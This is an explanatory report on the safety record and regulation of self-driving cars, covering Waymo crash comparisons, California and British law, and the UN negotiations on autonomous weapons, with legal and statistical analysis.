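Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. The newest independent comparison is a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Those figures imply about 64 Waymo crashes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 76% for the reduction if crashes are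 independent and the human rate is exact.

Waymo published larger figures in September 2026. It reported 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). The company put the reduction at 82%, which implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. On the same assumptions, the interval for the reduction is 79% to 84%.

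In earlier research, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crash reports with human crash rates, which they adjusted for road type, vehicle type and unreported crashes. A separate study compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of human drivers from the same postal areas. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises both.

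| Comparison | Driverless miles | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 80% in crashes with a reported injury, 55% in police-reported crashes |
| Insurance claims, 2024 | 25.3 million | 92% in injury claims, 88% in property damage claims |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026 | About 50 million | 68% in crashes |
| Waymo, September 2026 | 271 million | 82% in crashes with an injury |

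The rows count different events, so the percentages cannot show whether Waymo has improved. The size of the benefit also depends on the kind of crash. In a later study of 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87% to 99%). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it can include companies that publish no mileage. Its results are consistent with this.

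All these comparisons depend on an estimate of what human drivers would have done on the same roads. Companies must report minor collisions that human drivers often don't, so researchers have to estimate the number of unreported human crashes. A rate pooled across cities can hide worse results in one of them. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin, where the district recorded most of the school bus violations. The figures also combine years of driving by many versions of the software, not only the current one.

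Deaths are much harder to measure than injuries. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the rule for clean records to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

miles needed without a death = −ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025 and reported 271 million in September 2026, so it has almost certainly passed 275 million since.

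Waymo's record does include two deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another driver then hit and killed the rider. Neither death suggests that Waymo's software drove badly, but the human rate includes deaths regardless of who caused them, so a fair comparison has to count both. With two deaths, the distance needed to show that Waymo's death rate is no higher than the human rate rises to about 578 million miles. That distance also depends on which human rate is used. At the 2022 US rate of about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, a record without deaths would need only 224 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate like the human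 one to within 20%.

### The average or the repeated failure

Waymo answered the criticism over school buses partly by citing its overall safety record. When it announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board had also looked at how often people illegally pass school buses.

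This reply has a serious argument behind it. If regulators take Waymo's cars off the road, many of its passengers will travel in cars with human drivers, who crash more. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, so the benefit of keeping its cars on the road is smaller than the crash rates suggest. If people drove themselves for only the occupied half of a million Waymo miles, they would have about 2.0 crashes at the Insurance Institute's rates, compared with 1.28 for Waymo over the full million. On these figures, a general ban would still cause more crashes than it prevented.

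The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating only during the hours when students use the buses, and only until the company had fixed a known fault. Little about that fault can be learned from a low crash rate, because a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count. A human driver with a spotless record would still get a ticket for the same violation. Children also rely partly on traffic stopping when they decide to cross, so each violation creates a danger even if no child is hit.

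Waymo's average safety record is good evidence that it should be allowed to operate, but poor evidence that a particular repair works. Regulators can act on a specific fault without shutting down the whole service, and Waymo itself accepted limits of this kind for floods and freeways. The school district's request was broader. It covered all driving in Austin for more than eight hours a day, and Waymo could fairly have objected to the cost. Much of that objection would not have applied to a limit covering only streets with school bus stops during those hours.

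### California's permits and its 2026 rules

California already regulates driverless cars by the conditions in which they operate. A company first gets a permit to test with a safety driver, then one to test without a driver, and finally a deployment permit. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies hold permits to test with a safety driver, down from a peak of 58, and only six have ever received a permit to test without one. To deploy its cars, a company must name the roads and conditions it designed them for and certify that they cannot drive themselves outside those limits. The DMV checks the application but largely relies on the company's own evidence.

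In April 2026, after three rounds of public comment, the state approved new rules to address a gap that had embarrassed police. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it to the DMV. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that what matters is how officials use the information. The notices could give the DMV an early record of repeated violations that cause no crash, which federal crash reports miss.

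Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can electronically order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Both measures would help in another power cut if the cars can still move. The rules also allow heavy driverless trucks for the first time, and the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have sued the DMV over that part (Teamsters, 2026).

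The DMV's strongest action against Waymo came on 11 November 2026, when it added a ban on freeways to the company's deployment permit. It called the cars' repeated entry into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), and noted that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. The ban lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action, whereas the cars in NHTSA's school bus query can keep driving while the agency investigates. A few days later, Waymo also paused freeway rides in its markets outside California.

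### Federal bills

No federal agency issues a comparable permit that it could restrict. Traditionally, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, but a driverless car is both vehicle and driver. A car without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from the federal vehicle standards, and the law limits each manufacturer to 2,500 exempted vehicles a year.

Congress has tried to change this since 2017, when the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act but the Senate did not pass a companion bill. In February 2026 a House subcommittee advanced a new bill of the same name. It would raise the limit on exemptions to 90,000 vehicles a year and require companies to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its stated use. It would also limit states' power to set performance rules for automated driving systems. Supporters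 want one national standard instead of 50 different ones. But in the freeway case a state agency ordered the cars off the road before Waymo had filed a federal recall, so a law that weakened state powers without giving NHTSA a similar power would remove the quickest check now available. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will have to be reintroduced.

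## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Traffic law works mainly by punishing drivers for offences such as speeding or running a red light, but a self-driving car has no human driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, a named company will be responsible for how each self-driving car drives, and the person in the driving seat will be immune from prosecution for it. The Act became law in May 2024, after a four-year review by the Law Commissions, the public bodies that recommend legal reforms. Its main provisions have yet to take effect.

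### Blaming the nearest human

Without a law of this kind, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the controls. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". The term compares the operator of an automated system, who absorbs the blame and so protects the system, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to make sense of a confusing situation. A moral crumple zone differs from a responsibility gap, where nobody had enough control to deserve blame, because someone is blamed despite having had little control.

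That person often had a job that people do badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that nobody can watch closely for long when almost nothing happens, and that operators who seldom use the controls lose the skill they need in an emergency. Improving the machine can therefore make its supervisor less attentive and less skilled. If a car needs correcting once every 1,000 miles, someone who drives 250 miles a week will have to watch the road for a month, on average, between corrections.

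Tesla's Autopilot can steer and control speed, but it depends on this kind of supervision from an attentive driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

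In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Particle.news' *Judge Upholds $243 Million Verdict Finding Tesla Partly Liable* put the company's share of the compensation at about $43 million, which implies total losses of about $130 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled earlier. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

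Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The company argues that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its share of the compensation, which would cut the total to about $172 million. The plaintiffs dispute this. In July 2026 a coalition of business groups asked the appeal court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would force carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which listed the appeal as pending.

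The verdict shows that a court can hold the manufacturer partly responsible, but it came more than six years after the crash and placed most of the fault on the driver. The British Act assigns responsibility before a car goes on the road.

### Authorising a self-driving car

The transport secretary may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if its equipment is in control and nobody is watching the road in order to step in. A system such as Autopilot fails this test because it needs a watchful driver. The Act therefore removes the supervision problem for authorised cars but not for driver assistance. On a British road, McGee would still have been the driver and would have had no immunity.

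Under the Act, a car drives "safely" if it drives to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if it has an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The government must write a statement of safety principles that explains how it will judge safety, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before any car can be authorised. The principles must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads safer than they would be without these cars.

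An authorisation can cover a single car or every car of one type. It lists each self-driving feature and the places and conditions in which that feature passes the test, such as motorways in daylight. The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if a car breaks a traffic rule or no longer passes the test, or if the company fails to meet a requirement. The secretary can also suspend an authorisation on suspicion of any of these problems while officials investigate. California suspended Cruise's permits in a similar way, but no US federal agency could have done so.

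### The company and the operator

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. The company must be competent, of good repute and financially sound. Its duty continues after a software update, so it cannot rely on an earlier version having passed.

A car commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a human were in control. Some driving offences depend on what the driver knew or intended, which makes no sense for software, so officials must assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind. After an infraction, the transport secretary can order the company to prevent similar ones, make amends to other road users or pay a penalty. Regulations will set the maximum penalty and may tie it to turnover,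 which would address Philip Koopman's objection that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a big company.

Cars that complete whole journeys with nobody on board who can take over will also need a licensed operator, who must detect and respond to problems during the journey. When a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin because a remote assistant had given it the wrong answer, the American recall covered the software but not the staff. British regulators could pursue the operator for such a mistake, but they could not also penalise the self-driving entity if the operator's failure was the whole cause. They would therefore have to decide whether the car should have recognised the bus by itself. This question matters less if the same company is both the operator and the self-driving entity.

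### The person in the driving seat

Other self-driving cars will need a person for part of the journey. While the car drives itself, this person is the "user-in-charge" under Part 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act and has immunity from any offence that arises from the way the car is driven. The government's *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024) explains that many traffic offences require no proof of intent or carelessness, so without immunity a court could convict someone for a mistake made by a car that the government had declared safe to leave unwatched.

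The immunity has limits. The user-in-charge must still hold a licence and be fit to drive, and is responsible for unpaid tolls and for where the car is parked after they get out. Anyone who tampers with the car so that it drives itself outside its authorised conditions loses the immunity. It is also an offence to switch on self-driving when the car is obviously in a dangerous state.

The most important limit on the user's immunity concerns the handover request, which the Act calls a "transition demand". A car approaching the end of a motorway, for example, may signal its user to take control within a set time, and the immunity ends when that time runs out. Users, including those with disabilities, must be able to perceive the request and have long enough to prepare. The car must keep driving safely and legally until the time runs out. It must then give a further alert and deal safely with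 a user who still does not respond.

### A red light during a handover

Suppose a car gives its user ten seconds to take over and then runs a red light. The Act leaves the actual length of this period to regulations. The legal outcome depends on when the car crosses the line and who is driving.

| The car crosses the line | The user | The company |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds after the request, still driving itself | Immune | Faces sanctions for the infraction and for failing to drive legally during the handover |
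| 6 seconds after the request, one second after the user took control | Immune if the car's earlier driving caused the offence and the user drove as well as a careful and competent driver could | May face sanctions for how the car drove before the user took control |
| 12 seconds after the request, with no response from the user | Liable, unless the car broke its rules for dealing with an unresponsive user | May face sanctions for the infraction |

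If a car runs the light just after making the request, the first row applies. The user commits no offence by failing to brake, even if there was time to brake. But users who claim immunity must prove that the car was driving itself and that the time allowed after the request had not run out. The best evidence will usually be the car's log, and the company that holds it faces sanctions if the user is telling the truth. The Act allows regulations that require companies to share such data, and this conflict of interest is a good reason to introduce them.

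The last row is less harsh on users than it looks. A user who failed to respond only has to present enough evidence to suggest that the car broke its rules for dealing with an unresponsive user. Prosecutors must then disprove this beyond reasonable doubt, which could be difficult because running a red light is not a safe way to deal with that situation.

If the car hit a cyclist, a separate Act, from 2018, would govern compensation. Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* explains that the 2018 Act introduced a single insurer for both the driver and any victim. The cyclist could claim from that insurer without first establishing whether the user or the company was to blame, and the insurer could then try to recover the money from whoever was.

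### False information and no-blame investigations

Companies face the harshest penalties for giving the government information that is false or misleading in a way that matters to safety, or for withholding safety information they have a duty to provide. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 years if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that accurate information would have revealed as a risk.

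To defend itself, the company must show that it took all reasonable precautions. Prosecutors do not have to prove that it intended to mislead, so it would not have been a defence in Britain that, as Cruise's lawyers found, the evidence did not establish such an intention. The government can also require each company to nominate a person responsible for its information. If the company commits the offence, that person is also guilty unless he or she took all reasonable precautions, and so is any senior manager who consented to the offence.

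These offences cannot help when a company does not know about a fault. Part 3 of the Act therefore creates inspectors who investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame, as aviation accident investigators do. They can demand data, search premises with a warrant, and interview witnesses and suspects before the police do. Their reports may include facts from which a reader could infer blame, but may not give an opinion about it. The government has not yet decided how far courts may use the reports. Engineers may speak less freely if courts can use what they say, but injured people will want the best available account of what happened.

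### Limits on marketing

Part 4 of the Automated Vehicles Act restricts marketing that could lead drivers to expect too much of their cars. A business commits an offence if it promotes a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether the car can legally drive itself. The government can also reserve particular words for authorised cars. Breaking either rule carries up to two years in prison.

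The first list of reserved words takes effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). It contains eight terms, including "self-driving", "driverless" and "drive itself". Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* notes that "robotaxi" and "AI driver" are not reserved and come under the general rule against confusion. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" contains the reserved term "self-driving", but "Autopilot" is not on the list, so a prosecutor would have to show that an advertisement using that name was likely to mislead.

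### Progress by late 2026

When the Act passed, the Department for Transport (2024) announced that self-driving vehicles could be on British roads by 2026. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation, including authorisation, and the immunity does not apply to anyone until then.

The department published a draft of the safety principles in June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. The consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets out ten. Cars should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, including at roadworks. They should respond to hazards, follow instructions from the emergency services and stay within the limits of their design. They should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, so a marked rise in deaths among cyclists would not be acceptable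 even if fewer car passengers died. A separate call for evidence, the UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, covers handover requests, operator licences, sanctions and investigations.

The government had launched a pilot programme by June 2026 (Future Transport News, *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles*, 2026). The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the vehicle certification agency to adapt its examiners' framework to automated cars, to help assess applications for commercial pilots. According to the consultation paper, Britain still had no self-driving vehicles in use at scale.

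### The United Nations regulation

Before authorisation, a car must pass type approval, the technical check required for every new car model. For self-driving cars, Britain plans to base this check on a new regulation from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which sets vehicle standards that many countries share. The regulation was still a draft in June 2026, and the department expected it to come into force in early 2027 if member countries adopted it.

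The draft requires a level of safety at least equal to that of a "competent and careful human driver", which is almost the same standard as the British Act's. Unlike older vehicle rules, it covers the manufacturer's organisation as well as the car. A manufacturer must have a safety management system, and assessors audit how it finds and controls risks. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, which supports claims about the car's safety with evidence. For example, results from simulations, test tracks and public roads might support a claim that the car detects pedestrians at night. Assessors also examine whether those test methods are reliable. Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them and report how they perform.

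The regulation combines prior approval with management duties. Monitoring can reveal that a claim in the safety case was wrong, as a claim about how Waymo's cars behave around school buses would have been after the August 2025 update. But the regulation covers only the driving system and its maker, so countries that adopt it will still need their own laws on who is legally responsible when a car runs a red light, who may operate an empty car, and what penalties a company faces for lying.

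### Criticisms of the standard and the evidence

The government received 80 responses when it asked in 2025 how the safety principles should work. Some called the proposed standard vague or unambitious, and several pointed out that the public expects far more of railways and airlines than of human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Members of the public at six government workshops also found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous.

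The department replies that a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard that officials could measure, and that going beyond the UN regulation would delay cars that could save lives. British courts already use nearly the same phrase to decide whether someone has driven carelessly. But they apply it to a single incident after it has happened, which is easier than applying it in advance to every journey a fleet will make.

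Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this because British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results and because collision records vary in quality between police forces. The department is right about authorisation, since the RAND figures imply that a small trial fleet would have to drive for years to show anything about deaths. Its argument is weaker for the annual safety report that the Act requires once cars are in use, because minor collisions and traffic infractions are common enough to give usable figures soon. Without a target, it will be hard to say when the fleet has fallen short.

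The department proposes to test behaviour, much as a driving examiner does, instead of setting a number. It assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers in the test will be as safe as careful drivers on the road. A short test works for people partly because examiners can take a lot for granted, such as that anyone who can steer through traffic also knows not to drive on with a person under the car. The Cruise collision showed that software can steer through traffic and still make that mistake.

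Critics also objected that the government will depend on safety cases written by the manufacturers. They compared this unfavourably with how Britain licenses human drivers and regulates medicines, and some asked for independent validation. The government concedes in its commentary that regulation of these vehicles "relies heavily on information provided by regulated bodies", but says officials will also draw on track and road tests, monitor cars in use, demand documents and prosecute companies that mislead them.

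Those powers are much stronger than the ones American regulators had over Cruise, but officials can use them well only if they know what to ask for. Several respondents wanted companies to report every near miss, partly because firms might otherwise leave out minor incidents. Manufacturers replied that near misses are a poor measure of safety, and others noted that no comparable figures exist for human drivers. That is a fair objection to using near misses to compare automated cars with human drivers, but they can still serve as a warning, since a car that repeatedly brakes late for cyclists has a fault worth investigating no matter how often human drivers do the same.

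## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets by itself after someone has switched it on. No treaty deals specifically with such weapons, and the EU's AI Act excludes military systems. The general laws of war do apply to autonomous weapons, but the only approval one needs is from the country that will use it. Since 2014 governments have discussed further rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

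### Three definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, whether or not it uses AI. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle.

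The US Defense Department uses almost the same wording in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Its definition includes weapons that a supervisor can override, but the directive does not apply to mines.

The Geneva negotiators settled on a third definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target parameters, or if it destroys only objects. Including weapons that destroy only objects answered an objection to the word "lethal". As Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* explained, lethality is an effect of a weapon rather than a characteristic of it.

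| Weapon | ICRC | US directive | Geneva text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine that explodes when someone steps on it | Yes | No | Unclear, since it hardly identifies a target |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while a sailor supervises | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loitering drone that circles until it finds a certain type of truck | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Homing missile fired at ships the crew has chosen | No | No | No |
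| Software that recommends targets to an officer | No | No | No |

Whether homing missiles count as autonomous weapons remained a problem until the last day of the expert talks, in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that a weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning the attack have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but is autonomous if they name only a category and the weapon chooses within it. He added that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

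All three definitions cover guns that navies have used for decades, so a ban on everything they include would have little support. The ICRC proposes prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricting the rest.

### The rules of war

Three rules of international humanitarian law matter most here. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. It protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

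An officer who fires an ordinary guided missile can apply these rules to one target at a known time. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger it, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that the user must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. An officer might be able to do this for a stretch of empty sea over an hour, but nobody can do it for a whole city over a week.

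The kind of target matters too. A tank is a military objective by nature and will still be one when the drone arrives, whereas a hotel is a military objective only while troops are using it. People are harder still to classify, because a sensor may not distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender from one about to shoulder it. Governments also disagree on the meaning of a white flag, which some treat as surrender and others as a request to talk.

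### A loitering drone and a pickup truck

The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant to strike utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers, which could also strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Suppose a commander sends a loitering drone over a district with 20 military pickups and 180 civilian ones, and the drone attacks anything with the size, shape and heat of a pickup. Even if its software recognises pickups perfectly, nine in ten of the vehicles that fit this profile are civilian. A better camera would not help, because military and civilian pickups both fit the profile.

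The engineers therefore add a second condition, a gun mounted on the back. The software detects the gun on 90% of the military pickups, but mistakes a ladder or a load of pipes for one on 5% of the civilian pickups. The civilian share of the matches is then

(180 × 0.05) ÷ (180 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.90) = 9 ÷ 27 ≈ 33%

Then families begin to flee the district, and the number of civilian pickups doubles to 360. The software's error rates are the same as in testing, but it now matches 18 civilian vehicles and 18 military ones, so half the possible targets are civilian.

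In the ICRC's view, launching this drone would be an indiscriminate attack if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. Proportionality is also hard to judge, because the commander cannot know how many people will be in or near the truck, or what destroying that particular truck will achieve. Precaution may require the commander to use a drone with a video link and a person confirming each strike, if one could do the job. Enemy jamming can make that impossible, which is one of the main military reasons for wanting autonomy, but it doesn't make an indiscriminate attack lawful.

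An air-defence radar is a much safer target for the same drone. Few civilian objects emit a similar signal, so the civilian share of matches stays low even when traffic is heavy. For this reason, the ICRC has proposed limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

### Unpredictability and opacity

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It compares using one to "blind firing". Its main concerns are weapons that keep learning after launch and swarms whose members affect one another's behaviour in ways that nobody programmed. War makes both less predictable, because the enemy will jam their sensors, feed them false signals and disguise targets.

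Governments that oppose new law argue that armies can deal with a weapon's unpredictability under the existing rules. They can test the weapon, confine it to a small area for a short time, and hold the commander responsible for using it. Gunners cannot predict where each shell will land either, but they know how widely the shells scatter and can decide whether that is acceptable near a village. On this view, a commander needs to know how often a drone makes mistakes but does not need to understand its inner workings.

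That is a good answer for conditions that resemble the tests. But a measured error rate is a poor guide to other conditions, and an enemy has good reason to create them. Some understanding of how the system works then helps. For example, a commander who knows that a drone relies on heat can keep it away from burning cars without waiting for a test that includes them.

Some supporters of autonomy go further and argue that it could save civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has pointed out that a robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself and does not act from fear or revenge. This would be an important advantage if the machine could tell whom to spare. In the pickup example, though, much of the danger came from the choice of target and the traffic, which a calmer attacker would also face.

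In Geneva, the two sides are closer than their speeches suggest. The December 2025 draft prohibits using these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It also recommends that states prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission through real-time learning. A July 2026 draft required a weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

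Legal review is the existing check on new weapons. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, must determine whether a new weapon would break international law before they adopt it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that they must review the weapon again if learning changes how it selects or attacks targets. Each state conducts its own review, usually in secret.

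### Sparrow's argument about responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that using fully autonomous weapons would be wrong because nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths they caused, and fighting justly requires that somebody can be. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own and without any malfunction or order. Its programmers and commander would have much the same excuses as the programmer and operator of Matthias's Mars vehicle, and punishing the machine makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares this to using child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are not fully responsible for what they do.

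One reply is that launching a weapon known to be unpredictable is reckless, so the commander deserves blame for that decision. Sparrow had already acknowledged that armies hold officers responsible for artillery that may miss, but he thought this became less fair the more the machine made its own choices. Marcus Schulzke (2013) argued that responsibility in an army is always shared, and that the people who design a weapon, approve it and set its orders can each be held responsible for their part. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) accepted that some deaths might be nobody's fault, but argued that a weapon that meets a fair standard of reliability could still be acceptable, just as people accept bridges knowing that a few will fail.

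Sparrow's argument applies best to a machine that can form its own reasons for killing, and the pickup drone is much simpler. A commander who launches it over a road full of refugees can easily foresee the harm, and so can anyone who approved its target profile. The harder problem in that case is convicting them, because prosecutors in war crimes cases usually have to prove intent or knowledge, and carelessness may not be enough.

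The Geneva draft affirms that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", requires states to ensure individual accountability, and calls for internal procedures to investigate possible violations. It doesn't settle how to divide blame, so an army could still blame only the operator who pressed the button, making them what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

### US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase does not require a person to approve each strike. American officials have said that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that a person may exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to launch the weapon.

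Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before formal development begins, and a similar group must agree before the armed forces receive the weapon. The directive exempts some systems, including supervised ones that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

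The testing duties are more specific than the phrase about judgement. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. After changing the software, engineers must test it again to check that earlier safety features still work.

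The Pentagon rewrote the directive in January 2023. It kept the phrase about human judgement, added the department's ethical principles for AI, set up a working group to advise on reviews, and extended the exemptions to supervised weapons that protect drones. A later defence secretary could change the policy without a vote in Congress. Congress has required only that the Pentagon report any changes within 30 days.

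### From expert meetings to a drafting mandate

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016. A formal group of government experts took over in 2017. In 2019 it produced eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. The CCW works by consensus, which in practice lets any member block a decision, so for years the group mostly restated existing law.

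In 2023, the experts received a new mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so that opponents of a treaty could join the drafting. By September 2025, 42 countries considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president called in 2023 for binding rules by 2026. In den Bosch acknowledged in March 2026 that governments would realistically miss that deadline, ThePrint reported. In August the two leaders renewed their appeal and warned that the world was close to "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", according to Al-Monitor (2026).

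The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September, but they had weakened its limits to reach that consensus. The December draft would have restricted the weapons to "military objects", which the ICRC took to mean objects that are military by nature. The July draft dropped this restriction and contained no ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC objected that a bus used to carry soldiers might have gone back to carrying civilians by the time a weapon struck it. The ICRC still thought the draft was good enough to start negotiating, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached the same conclusion about the adopted text.

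Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations. It stated for the record that references to human judgement and control did not require constant direct control of a weapon, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. The text therefore has the support of countries that want a treaty and at least one that does not.

In October, a group of seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, instead suggested 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The CCW's review conference then met in Geneva in November.

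At the talks, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing law covers autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

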